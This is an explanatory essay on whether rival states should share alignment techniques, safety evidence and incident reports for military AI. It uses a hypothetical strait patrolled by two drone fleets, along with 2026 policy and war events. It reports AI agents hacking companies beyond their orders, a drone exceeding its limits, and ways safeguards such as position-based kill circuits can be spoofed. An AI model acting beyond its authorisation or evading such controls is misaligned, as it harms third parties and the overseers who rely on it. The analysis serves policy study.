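# Whether rival states should share alignment techniques and safety evidence for military AI

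## What could be shared and why it matters

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use to advise on, plan or carry out operations. It includes software that proposes targets to a staff officer, cyber agents that work inside computer networks, and autonomous weapons, which the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines, roughly, as weapons that pick and engage targets on their own once activated. States build these systems to use against each other, but a state can also suffer when its rival's system acts outside its orders, because an attack nobody ordered can start a fight that neither government wanted.

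The proposal that rivals help each other keep military AI under control has precedents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In November 2024 Washington and Beijing agreed to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite both cases in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They discuss AI safety research in general, not weapons, but their conclusion that the danger of cooperating depends on exactly what the two sides share also applies to military AI.

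### What military AI does now

In the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the military has used AI mainly to advise people. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, that AI tools do the first screening of incoming data, which frees analysts to verify it. People familiar with the operations said one of the tools is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which draws on more than 150 data sources. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 by the one-month mark. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported in September that more than 100,000 personnel now use Maven. The software mainly saves time. *AI warfare is here* (CBS News, 2026)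 covers an exercise in Morocco where an American officer said that a targeting decision took three minutes, when it might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person still approved the target and ordered the artillery to fire.

In Ukraine, AI steers some attack drones, but only for part of the flight. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises findings from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Small attack drones that a pilot flies by video hit their targets 10 to 20 percent of the time. Software that takes over the final approach raises this to between 70 and 80 percent, because the drone no longer needs a steady radio link or a skilled pilot. The think tank found no Ukrainian system that runs the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it.

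The war with Iran also brought AI-equipped boats into combat. On 12 July 2026, three Corsairs, 24-foot uncrewed vessels with a range of over 1,000 nautical miles, struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas, on the Strait of Hormuz. According to Military Times' *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (2026), it was the first time American forces had used sea drones in combat. The manufacturer advertises an "embedded AI stack", but press accounts of the strike do not make clear how much the boats steered themselves. Iran has sea drones too, and MarineLink reported at least two Iranian attacks with them in the Gulf earlier in the war. The technology is not yet mature, and The Jerusalem Post described the American effort to build a fleet as behind schedule and troubled by technical problems.

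People remain in charge of most of this, at least formally, but that may not last. In a targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Developers have gone further in trials. Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, describes a closed test in California in which the startup Scout AI gave its system one command. A large AI model planned the mission and delegated parts of it to smaller models aboard a ground vehicle and several drones, and one drone destroyed a truck with nobody intervening in real time. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, says in the same article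 that it is difficult to verify that such models behave reliably.

### Two fleets in one strait

Suppose two rival states, A and B, both run AI-directed naval drones in the same strait. The drones can patrol, follow other vessels and attack. Each government limits where and when its drones may operate and which kinds of vessel they may engage, and requires them to contact an operator when a case is unclear. A has better methods for keeping its drones within these limits. B's drones are about as fast and as well armed, but occasionally one does something that nobody in B's navy told it to do.

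The case is hypothetical, though Hormuz in 2026 comes fairly close to it. The hypothetical adds AI direction on both sides and a known gap in how well each side controls its AI.

### What alignment means for a weapon

In civilian AI research, alignment often means agreement with human values or the interests of humanity at large. In the narrower military sense, an AI is aligned if it does what its own state's lawful chain of command intends and stays within its orders. American policy contains a similar idea without calling it alignment. The Department of Defense directive requires autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a set time and area, "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and to break off or obtain further operator input if they cannot. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June 2026 presidential memorandum calls for fielded systems that are "robust,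 steerable, controllable".

Alignment prevents attacks that nobody ordered. If B's admirals order an attack on A's ships, B's aligned drones will still carry it out as ordered. The directive states that reducing failures does not mean minimizing risk by never engaging targets.

Several other things can go wrong with a weapon, and people easily confuse them. For its own purposes, the directive groups them under "failure", which it defines to include human error, bad code, jamming, decoys, enemy cyber-attacks and unforeseen situations on the battlefield. A rival deciding what help to give has to distinguish between them because each has a different remedy.

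On the opening day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its findings. Press reports summarised by O'Connor blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while former officials say that the AI systems in the war largely performed as programmed. If those accounts hold up, no machine exceeded its orders at Minab. The strike hit the wrong target because the information behind it was inaccurate, and a more obedient system using the same data would have made the same mistake.

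Security against hacking is another separate matter. If an outsider breaks into the radio link of one of B's drone boats and sends it at a tanker, the boat's training may have no flaw. It carries out commands that look as if they came from headquarters, and the better it follows commands, the more useful it is to the intruder. The remedies are measures such as encryption and tamper-proofing. American policy lists this kind of protection separately from control. According to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026), the June memorandum calls for systems that are steerable and controllable, and also for protection from unauthorised interference.

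Suppose another of B's drones receives a valid order to keep foreign vessels out of a stretch of water until noon. Its sensors work and its link is secure. At noon it is chasing a retreating vessel, and it continues across the boundary into A's waters because its training rewarded driving vessels off and gave too little weight to the time limit and the boundary. This is an alignment failure, because the drone is good at its task but pursues it beyond its orders, much as some civilian AI agents did in 2026.

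Capability, finally, is how well a system can do a task, whoever it serves. The Ukrainian guidance software is a pure example because it raises the hit rate of any drone that carries it, and would do the same for an army that captured it. Capability is harder to separate from safety for boats in a strait. A drone that can tell a ferry from a frigate at long range is a better weapon, but it is also better able to follow an order to leave ferries alone. A capability spillover is a gain in capability that a safety method brings with it, whether or not anyone intended it.

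### Techniques, evidence and reports

A could offer B an alignment technique, meaning a method of training, testing or design that makes a system more likely to be aligned. B would use it to change its own boats. The technique might be the way A trains its boats to break off at a boundary, or a separate circuit that cuts power to the weapon when a boat is outside the permitted area.

Safety evidence is information offered to show that a system is under control, such as test results, failure rates or records of human authorisation. It changes what one side believes about the other's boats, and B may want it from A as much as A wants it from B. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish verifying a claim that someone has already made about a system from evaluating the system to find out something new. If A wants only to confirm B's statement that a human approves every shot, B can in principle provide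 that confirmation and reveal little else. An open-ended examination of the boat would not limit what A learns in this way.

The states could also exchange reports of incidents at sea. The most useful may concern near misses, failures that could have caused harm but did not. Bucknall and colleagues observe that existing public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, and that any reporting scheme would need a common definition of an incident and a rule on who learns what. The American directive focuses on "unintended engagement", a use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. A boat that strayed over the boundary and turned back without firing would not count as an unintended engagement, although A would want to know about it. More basically, a navy can report only the failures it has looked for. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense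 Departments, told O'Connor that a military which does not assess the effects of its operations with AI cannot say whether its tools are making things better or worse.

### A scale of disclosure

"Sharing" can mean anything from publishing a sentence to handing over the software. Five levels cover most of the range.

| Level | What A would give B | What B could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated principle | "Our boats stop at the boundary or call an operator" | Hold A to its word |
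| Test method | The simulated encounters that every boat must pass before it goes to sea | Examine its own boats in the same way |
| Test results | How often A's boats crossed the boundary, in which weather and under what jamming | Judge how far to trust A's boats, and learn when they fail |
| Training data | The recorded encounters and corrections from which A's boats learned | Train its own boats, and infer what A's sensors pick up |
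| The model itself | The trained software that directs the boats | Run it, copy it and practise against it |

States already disclose some information at the lowest level. The American directive is public, so any rival can read it, and it goes a little way towards describing test methods. It requires testers to look for unanticipated behaviour and, after software changes, to check that critical safety features have not degraded, but it does not explain how to run those tests. It makes an under secretary responsible for establishing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but does not state them. It also excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms, so even as a statement of principle it covers only part of military AI. In June 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expected the Pentagon to update the policy soon, perhaps radically.

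The scale ranks disclosures by how much of A's system B receives, which only roughly tracks how dangerous they are. Bucknall and colleagues separate the risk that cooperation strengthens a rival from the risk that it exposes sensitive information, and the two do not rise together. Test results give B almost nothing to build with, but a table of the conditions in which A's boats lose their way would be very useful to anyone planning to fight them. Simulated encounters with fishing boats, based on public charts and ordinary traffic, might harm A less even though B could train on them.

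Incident reports vary widely in how much they disclose. "One of our boats crossed the line on Tuesday through a software fault" reveals little more than a stated principle, whereas the full sensor log of the same event is training data. Techniques vary too, and some cannot be conveyed in writing alone. Part of what A's engineers know is likely to be tacit knowledge, which nobody can fully write down and which passes mainly through working together. B might receive an excellent manual, fail to get the method working, and ask A's engineers to come and help. The two sides would then be disclosing far more than the manual.

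To decide whether to help B, and how far up the scale to go, A has to weigh the gain against the loss before it knows whether there will be a war. A gains if B's drones do not attack by mistake, since one unordered attack on a tanker or a patrol boat could pull both navies into a fight. But the same transfer could also hurt A by making B's drones more useful in war, because B can send out boats that reliably keep to their orders in larger numbers, on harder missions and closer to A's coast. B might also take more risks in peacetime because each one is less dangerous, a pattern known as risk compensation.

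## The case for sharing alignment techniques with a rival

The argument for sharing appeals to A's own safety. A does not have to trust B or hope for better relations with it. It is enough that B's mistakes endanger A and that A knows how to prevent some of them. For the two fleets in the strait, the argument runs:

1. If one of B's drones attacks without orders, A suffers harm.
2. A may be unable to tell the attack from a deliberate one, and may retaliate.
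3. B will not fix the problem alone, or not in time.
4. A can supply a fix that costs A less than the danger it removes.

If all four premises are true, A should help B, even if the two may later go to war.

### A "Permissive Action Link for AI"

The argument comes from nuclear weapons policy. Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, said that any new nuclear power should get help to prevent unauthorised use of its weapons. Jason Matheny applied the idea to AI when he called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". Matheny sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), as CSET's *AI War Games and the Challenge of China* notes. The commission's 2021 report contains a version of the same proposal, so his remark and the report are not independent endorsements.

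The commission was also more cautious than Matheny's phrase suggests. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* calls for research into ways to stop unauthorised people from using an autonomous weapon or changing its key settings. It adds that the United States could share these methods with Russia and China "if appropriate", which allows sharing without recommending it. NSCAI's online summary of the chapter includes the call to develop such features but does not mention Russia or China. The methods also address security more than alignment. They might keep an intruder out of B's boats, but they would not have stopped the boat that chased a vessel past its boundary.

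An endnote to the chapter comes closer to alignment. It describes an AI counterpart to the PAL that would reduce the risk of unauthorised or accidental escalation by an AI system without greatly improving the system's military performance. The commission was not sure that such a technology existed, but wanted the government to decide case by case whether to cooperate if someone developed one.

A direct copy of the nuclear lock, the PAL, would not be enough, because it checks only whether someone with authority has released the weapon. B's straying boat had a valid order, so the lock would have opened. The boat needed a device that kept checking after release whether it was still within that order. The separate circuit that cuts power to the weapon outside a permitted area does this. It needs only a clock, a position and a boundary, and it makes the boat no better at finding or hitting anything.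 However, it works only while the boat has an accurate position, which jamming can prevent, and it enforces only limits that can be written as times and coordinates. An order to leave ferries alone depends on recognising ships, which is both a safety feature and a military capability. A PAL for AI is therefore plausible for limits on time and place, but doubtful for orders that depend on recognising targets.

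Later writers have mostly kept this reasoning but are more careful about what they recommend. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) accepts that the United States may wish to "keep its competitors safer to assure its own safety", and it lists crises caused by failures of autonomous military systems among the risks that may require cooperation. But it says it is safer to avoid technical matters and discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting.

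Two other American institutions go further, although neither writes specifically about military AI. Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes that the United States and China share ways of testing whether a model can evade its human operator, and favours techniques that add much more safety than capability. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* includes alignment itself among the subjects on which the two countries could exchange best practice. It adopts a suggestion by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment that they do so in "parallel", with neither making its safety measures conditional on concessions from the other. This fits an argument from self-interest, that if A gains whenever B's boats become more obedient, A has a reason to help even when B offers nothing in return.

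### Why rivals cooperate on dangerous technology

Bucknall and colleagues list several reasons why rivals have cooperated on strategic technology. One is that a country that leads in a technology may share it unilaterally because sharing serves its own interests. Their example is the PAL, whose early form was simple enough for the Americans to explain without giving away sensitive weapons information. This reason is the closest on the list to A's position, but it applies only when the leader can hand over the safety device without handing over the weapon.

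Rivals also cooperate to make each other more predictable. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members flew unarmed surveillance aircraft with agreed sensors over each other's territory, which reduced uncertainty about what the other side was doing. A's worry about misreading an attack in the strait comes from similar uncertainty. But the treaty gave its members information without improving anyone's weapons, so it is a better precedent for exchanging safety evidence than for exchanging techniques.

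States also cooperate on risks that none can manage alone, as when the United States and China agreed to act jointly against money laundering through cryptocurrency. A can manage part of its risk alone by arming its patrol boats and keeping its tankers away from B's drones, but it cannot retrain the drones. The last reason on the list is to pool money and expertise, as states did for the International Space Station, but this has little to do with two navies that build their weapons separately.

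Bucknall and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. They suggest that a state that develops a technique that reliably stops AI systems from copying and improving themselves without human approval could share it, provided that doing so lowers global risk and reveals nothing sensitive. Both conditions are harder to meet when the AI system is a weapon.

Scientists from rival countries have also argued that they face a common danger. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior Western and Chinese researchers. Their Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), urges states to cooperate on governance, prepare for emergencies and support research into independent verification. The version in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* would require developers of the most advanced AI to show their own country's authorities that their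 systems will not cross red lines, which include replicating autonomously and deceiving their creators. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists a later meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, on misalignment and the need for international cooperation.

These statements are good evidence that researchers on both sides take loss of control seriously, but weak evidence that navies should exchange techniques, because proving to one's own government that a system is safe is very different from helping a foreign military make its weapons safer. The term "public good" is still useful. Economists use it for something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it, which gives each of them a reason to let others pay. If the drones in B's navy are obedient, A's sailors share the benefit without contributing anything.

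### Accidents that look like attacks

The harm in the first premise could be a sunken patrol boat, a burning tanker or dead crew. It becomes a matter for governments because A might mistake the accident for a deliberate act. NSCAI expected unintended escalation from systems that fail to perform as intended, from untested interactions between the two sides' systems, and from human or machine errors in interpreting events. It also expected AI to speed up warfare and leave less time to de-escalate.

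Suppose B's drone fires on one of A's patrol boats, and B's government says the drone malfunctioned. That may be true, but B would say the same if it had ordered the attack and wanted to avoid the consequences. If A always accepts the explanation, B can attack and blame a malfunction, but if A never does, it will treat every accident as an act of war. Most governments would judge by the circumstances and would sometimes be wrong.

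A shared technique reduces the number of accidents and so the number of occasions for this mistake. But once A knows that B's boats rarely disobey, A will find B's explanation harder to believe the next time one does, so each accident becomes more likely to provoke retaliation. The total danger can still fall, but by less than the number of accidents does.

### Why B might not fix its own drones

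Critics have a good reply, that B already has strong reasons to control its own weapons. A drone that ignores its orders may sink one of B's own ships or start a war that B is not ready for, so B's admirals will want a better one. An authoritarian government may care about this even more than a democratic one, since it has particular reason to fear armed forces that act without its permission. If B is going to fix its drones anyway, A would be taking a risk for a benefit it would soon get without sharing.

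The reply is right that B will want control, but B may not pay for as much control as A needs. Suppose better testing would cost B $10 million a year and prevent accidents that do $18 million of damage, $7 million of it to B and $11 million to A and the owners of passing ships combined. B would be spending $10 million to save itself $7 million, so it declines, although everyone together would be $8 million better off. The figures are invented, but the pattern is familiar from pollution.

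This explanation partly conflicts with the worry about retaliation. If A retaliates after every accident, B is harmed by its own accidents too and has more reason to test. B is therefore most likely to underinvest in testing when retaliation is severe but rare enough for planners to ignore, or when the damage falls mainly on neutral ships whose governments cannot retaliate.

Competition gives B another reason to test too little. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021) observes that militaries pursue new technologies that could help them fight because they want to avoid fielding inferior capabilities. Each additional month of testing keeps B's boats in port while A's are at sea. Formal models of racing are also meant to represent this pressure. NSCAI expected the same pressure to push states to field untested systems, and to prefer systems that react quickly and leave people less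 time to intervene. It cited Russia's use in Syria of ground robots that had limited autonomy and performed poorly.

The commission's wider judgement of America's rivals deserves more caution. It found that Russia and China had published nothing equivalent to the American directive on autonomous weapons, and concluded that they probably lacked comparable procedures for lawful and accountable use. But it also described their procedures as secret, "if they exist at all", and secret procedures could still be strict. The commission was also an American body, writing in 2021, and it considered America's own procedures sufficient.

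B may also not know that it has a problem. The boat that chased an intruder out of B's waters and kept going would have driven the intruder off, and its mission report might count that as a success, because only A saw it cross the line. Civilian developers, who can read their systems' logs when they like, have missed much worse. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack had ended a week earlier, and Hugging Face had already made it public. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists other cases that developers have since disclosed, including one in which Google admitted that its Gemini model hacked three companies in May during testing. These were civilian systems, many of them under test, but a navy has less information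 about its boats when they spend hours out of radio contact.

Ignorance is the easiest of the three explanations for A to address, and A may not need to share a technique to do it. Telling B where and when its boat crossed the line might be enough. If B knows about the fault but has decided that fixing it costs too much, a free technique helps more because it lowers that cost. It helps least if B is under pressure to field systems quickly, since B still has to take its boats out of service to install and test the technique.

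### Whether A has a fix worth giving

The last premise is the most demanding because it requires A to have a fix that works, B to be willing to use it, and the fix to remove more danger than it creates for A.

A may well have something to offer on keeping a system within a boundary or time limit. It is less clear that A can help with the large AI models that developers now want to plan whole missions. LawAI says that "no one knows" how to ensure that humans stay reliably in control of the most capable systems. If so, A's best technique may fail in B's boats as it does in A's own, and could leave both navies overconfident. The Carnegie Endowment sees an American lead, because technical research on frontier AI safety has a longer history in the United States than in China. But it also thinks that both countries have experience worth sharing, and A could turn out to need B's help with a particular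 fault.

B has reason to be suspicious of help from A. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a state could hide a backdoor in infrastructure that rivals develop together, and B's engineers would look for one in any software from A. They would more readily accept a written method that they could check and implement themselves.

Whether the fix is worth its cost to A can be put as an inequality. Let *λ* be the number of unordered attacks A expects from B's drones each year, *r* the share of them that the fix prevents, and *T* the number of years by which B gets the fix sooner than it would have found it alone. A then avoids *λrT* attacks. Each would have cost A the direct damage *D*, plus the cost of a war *W* multiplied by the chance *m* that the attack starts one. Sharing pays if

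*λrT*(*D* + *mW*) > *C*

where *C* is everything A loses by sharing, including the use B could make of the technique in a war.

Suppose A expects one such attack every five years, the fix prevents half of them, and sharing gives B the fix two years earlier than it would otherwise have it. A then avoids 0.2 attacks on average. If one attack in twenty leads to war, sharing lowers the chance of war by about 1 percentage point. That is a large benefit if the technique is a circuit that cuts power at a boundary, but it may not be enough to justify sharing a technique that makes B's whole fleet more dangerous.

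The inequality also shows that if B would soon have found the fix itself, sharing it gives A only a few months of added safety, because *T* is short. People usually treat B's likely progress as a reason to share, since A also gives up only a few months of advantage. RAND considers the argument that China's researchers will sooner or later discover most of what American researchers know, and answers that even a lead of months could matter. Sharing is most valuable when B is far from a solution, but that is also when A has the longest lead to lose.

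Reasoning alone can settle little of this. It is close to obvious that an unordered attack would harm A, and economic theory gives good grounds to expect some underinvestment by B. The empirical questions are how often military AI exceeds its orders, how governments interpret an ambiguous attack, and how large *C* is. The size of *C* depends on whether A can share an alignment technique without also sharing capability. The inequality also leaves out risk compensation, which could raise *λ* again and cancel part of A's gain.

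## The case for withholding alignment techniques from a rival

Opponents of sharing can agree that B's drones endanger A, but they argue that *C*, everything A loses by sharing, is larger than supporters think. Their side currently has more influence in Washington. In September 2026, just after a summit with China's president Xi Jinping, President Trump said the United States should not combine its AI efforts with China's. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He was talking about AI in general, but the objection is, if anything, stronger for weapons.

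### Reliability is military power

Commanders hold back weapons they cannot trust. Suppose B owns 100 drone boats but keeps 80 in port because its admirals doubt that the boats will stay within their orders. If A's technique removes that doubt, A faces five times as many boats at sea, although none is faster or more accurate than before. The objection therefore holds even for a technique with no capability spillover, such as the circuit that cuts power to the weapon outside a permitted area. Sharing the technique might also increase accidents. If each boat strays half as often but five times as many go out, A should expect two and a half times as many accidents.

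American policy rests on similar reasoning. Insurance Journal's *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) quotes a passage from the White House's July 2025 plan about how the unpredictability of advanced AI makes it hard to use in defence. Breaking Defense reports that the plan's remedies include a research programme on understanding and controlling AI, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. If the United States expects better control to make AI more useful to its own forces, it should expect the same for China's.

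RAND applies this argument to China. China would be more likely to use AI in important military roles if the AI were more trustworthy and controllable, and that would make China a more formidable competitor. China might also deploy systems that are only slightly safer, and still unreliable, in roles where they could spark a crisis.

The same worry arose over nuclear weapons. Some American officials in the 1960s feared that the Soviet Union would be bolder about putting its forces on alert if it had better locks on its weapons. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies the control of nuclear weapons, later warned that such locks may encourage the high-alert posture that the giver wants to avoid. According to RAND, one reason American policymakers did not share the technology with Pakistan was that they thought Pakistan might keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had more control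 over their launch. These predictions about how a rival would behave need to be tested against what states have done.

The best reply is that armed forces also field weapons they do not fully trust. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". The strategy includes Secretary Pete Hegseth's instruction to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Hegseth also said the department now treats barriers to testing and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. If B's leaders think the same way, all 100 boats are already in the strait, and A's help would make them more obedient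 without adding to their number.

Hegseth's statements show only what he wants, and a captain at sea may be more cautious. But given those statements, A cannot assume that distrust will keep B's boats in port. If distrust keeps them there, few boats are out causing accidents, so A has little to gain from sharing and a lot to lose. If B has sent them out anyway, A has more to gain and less to lose. A can get some idea of which is true by counting the boats at sea, but a peacetime count could mislead it. B might hold back the boats it distrusts for years and then send them all out in a crisis, when an accident would be most dangerous.

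### An aligned weapon serves whoever commands it

If B's government decides to seize the strait, aligned drones will help it do so. RAND makes a similar point about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The method can teach a model to support the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party as easily as freedom and equality.

Unreliable drones may even protect A a little, since B's admirals have a reason to put off a war if they can't count on their boats. Losing this protection could easily outweigh the benefit of sharing. In the earlier example, A's technique lowered the chance of an accidental war by about 1 percentage point over two years. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that B deliberately starts a war in that time. Dependable boats would cancel the gain if they raised this chance to 11 percent, or if the chance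 stayed the same but the war did 10 percent more harm to A.

People who see the rival's intentions as the main danger usually want A to protect itself by staying ahead. The most developed version of this argument is Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire handled AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council, and wrote the article before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. He estimates that China is eight months behind in AI and that tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He thinks China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits and keep to them. Until then, he expects Beijing to use safety talks mainly to obtain technology, and he would confine any dialogue to safety, excluding export controls.

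McGuire's evidence includes the official AI talks of 2024, to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. The Carnegie Endowment, which supports exchanging some testing methods, gives much the same account and also rejects any deal that trades chips for safety commitments. Members of the Trump administration share McGuire's faith in the American lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called keeping it "of utmost importance" and said the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). Trump has said that winning the competition would help address the risks of AI (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

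But a lead cannot deter an attack that nobody ordered. A's threat to retaliate can discourage B's admirals from ordering an attack, but it cannot stop a drone boat from misjudging a boundary. At most, it gives the admirals a reason to test the boat better. A also benefits from B's control over its boats once fighting has started, because A needs them to stop when a ceasefire begins.

The history McGuire cites does not clearly support him either. He writes that nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow produced nothing substantive until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that two agreements followed within nine months. The United States had the larger arsenal throughout those fruitless years, so its lead alone was not enough to secure an agreement. McGuire also argues that the United States and China should not help each other develop advanced models, just as the superpowers never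 helped each other's nuclear weapons programmes. But the Americans did tell the Soviets about the locks on their nuclear weapons. His rule is a good reason to withhold a model that plans missions, but it does not obviously cover a circuit that cuts power at a boundary.

A still has to judge what kind of rival it faces. The case for withholding techniques is very strong if the rival government is waiting for its chance to attack, but much weaker if it mostly wants to avoid a war.

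### Showing B how to defeat A's safeguards

Sharing techniques could weaken A's own boats as well as improve B's, because B could exploit safeguards that are working as designed. If A explains its power-cutting circuit, B learns that A's boats disarm themselves whenever they calculate that they have left the permitted area. B could then broadcast false satellite-navigation signals to switch off A's weapons in the middle of a fight. If A reveals that its boats contact an operator when they cannot identify a vessel, B could disguise its attack boats as fishing vessels and jam the radio link.

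Sharing tests can reveal weaknesses too. If A gave B a list of the encounters that A's boats must pass in simulation, B would learn what A's engineers had prepared for and could look for situations missing from the list.

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs answered this kind of worry by arguing that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. PALs fit this principle well, because knowing how the lock works does not reveal the code. Secrecy may not protect A for long anyway, since B can provoke A's boats in the strait and watch where they turn back.

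The answer works less well for AI because a trained model has no key that A can keep secret. Its weakness may be a habit it learned in training, such as hesitating near small wooden boats, and retraining takes longer than changing a code. A can safely explain a mechanism if it can keep the settings secret and change them often, as it can with the coordinates and time limits in the circuit. It should be more careful about describing what its models have learned. A could also give B a method it does not use in its own boats, though B's engineers would want to know why.

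Even exchanging incident reports raises the problem of protecting sensitive information. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, that how long the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect such information.

### Approving AI weapons in front of other states

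A third state that has not yet built AI weapons might watch A help B and conclude that A finds such weapons acceptable. It might also conclude that A gives free engineering advice only to navies that already have dangerous drones.

This concern, too, comes from nuclear policy. In *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, Feaver and Niou (1996) consider whether the United States should condemn, strike or assist a state that acquires nuclear weapons in defiance of the nonproliferation regime. It is hard to insist that a state give up its arsenal while helping to look after it. But refusing to help also has risks. Feaver and Niou point out that by denying countries critical materials, the regime makes it more likely that states that build weapons anyway will have unsafe arsenals.

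The concern applies only weakly to AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, and A could undermine that rule by helping a state that broke it. No comparable treaty covers AI weapons. Other governments also learned far more about the United States' attitude from its use of sea drones in combat at Bandar Abbas than they would from a technical note to a rival. If states later banned some autonomous weapons, helping B with those weapons would be much harder to justify.

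The reward for building dangerous drones would remain even without a treaty. A could remove it by offering the same technique to everyone, much as Agnew proposed helping any new nuclear power, but that would make every other navy's drones more dependable too.

### The price at home

A president who helps a rival's navy gives political opponents an easy accusation. If one of B's drones later kills A's sailors on B's orders, the president will have to explain why A's engineers improved it, and nobody will be able to point to the accidents the technique prevented. The suspicion can also spread to other exchanges, as it did after the Cox Report, a 1999 congressional investigation into Chinese acquisition of American nuclear secrets. Trump would find such help harder to defend because he has said publicly that a leader in AI does not open up. VOA reports that McGuire thinks the limited results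 of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

However, this political harm falls on the leader and does not directly affect the country's security. It can explain why a government refuses a good exchange, but it doesn't show that the exchange is bad. The harm also depends on what the government shares. The administration that refused to open up American AI agreed to the incident channel in the same month. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the two countries share AI research, so at least some people defend the idea publicly. As Ding points out in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), even the Cold War did not rule out cooperation on nuclear safety.

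Domestic politics affects security when a scandal over one exchange with a rival ends another. A government might reasonably refuse to share a useful alignment technique if the domestic outcry would also close a channel for incident reports.

### What each argument counts against

The five arguments do not all apply to the same kinds of sharing.

| Argument for withholding | Alignment techniques | Evidence about A's own boats | Incident reports |
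|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability is military power | Against any technique that works | Little force | Against reports that help B fix its boats |
| Aligned weapons serve an aggressor | Against any technique that works | Little force | Against reports that help B fix its boats |
| B could defeat A's safeguards | Against techniques that A also uses | Strong, especially for results that show when boats fail | Against detailed logs |
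| Help signals approval | Against help designed for weapons | Little force | Little force |
| Leaders pay a price at home | Strong | Moderate | Weaker, but still present |

The domestic objection is the only one that applies to everything A might share, and it depends least on whether sharing would make A safer. The two most serious objections to giving B a technique are that it makes B's forces more usable and that those forces may serve an aggressor. Neither applies much to evidence about A's own boats, because sharing that evidence doesn't change B's boats. A's main worry about sharing evidence is exposing its own weaknesses.

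Reports need more care than the table can show. A short notice about one of A's own boats reveals little. But if A tells B exactly how one of B's boats went wrong, A may help B repair the fault and trust its whole fleet more. B would then get some of the benefit of an alignment technique even though A hadn't shared one.

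## The case for a limited exchange, and what the United States and China have agreed

The main objections to helping B improve its drones hardly apply to warning B that one of A's drones has gone missing. Some analysts therefore think rivals should exchange warnings, risk-management practices and testing methods, but not alignment techniques. In the strait, A would tell B when it lost contact with one of its boats. It might also say that it retests every boat after a software update, and describe the kinds of situations it tests. It would not explain how it trains the boats to turn back at a boundary.

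The United States and China moved towards this position in the autumn of 2026, although very little of what they have put in writing concerns weapons.

### Talking about risk without handing over technology

RAND argued for a limited exchange in January 2025. Its main concern was capability spillover, which is less likely when countries only discuss how to manage risk. It suggested that the United States and China compare their risk-management frameworks, since the American standards agency NIST and a Chinese industry alliance have each written one. They could also discuss red lines, the points at which a system's abilities or behaviour should cause more concern, and what they have learned about running a safety institute.

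The United States might also learn from China about incident reporting. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea. RAND thinks China's experience could help them design a scheme.

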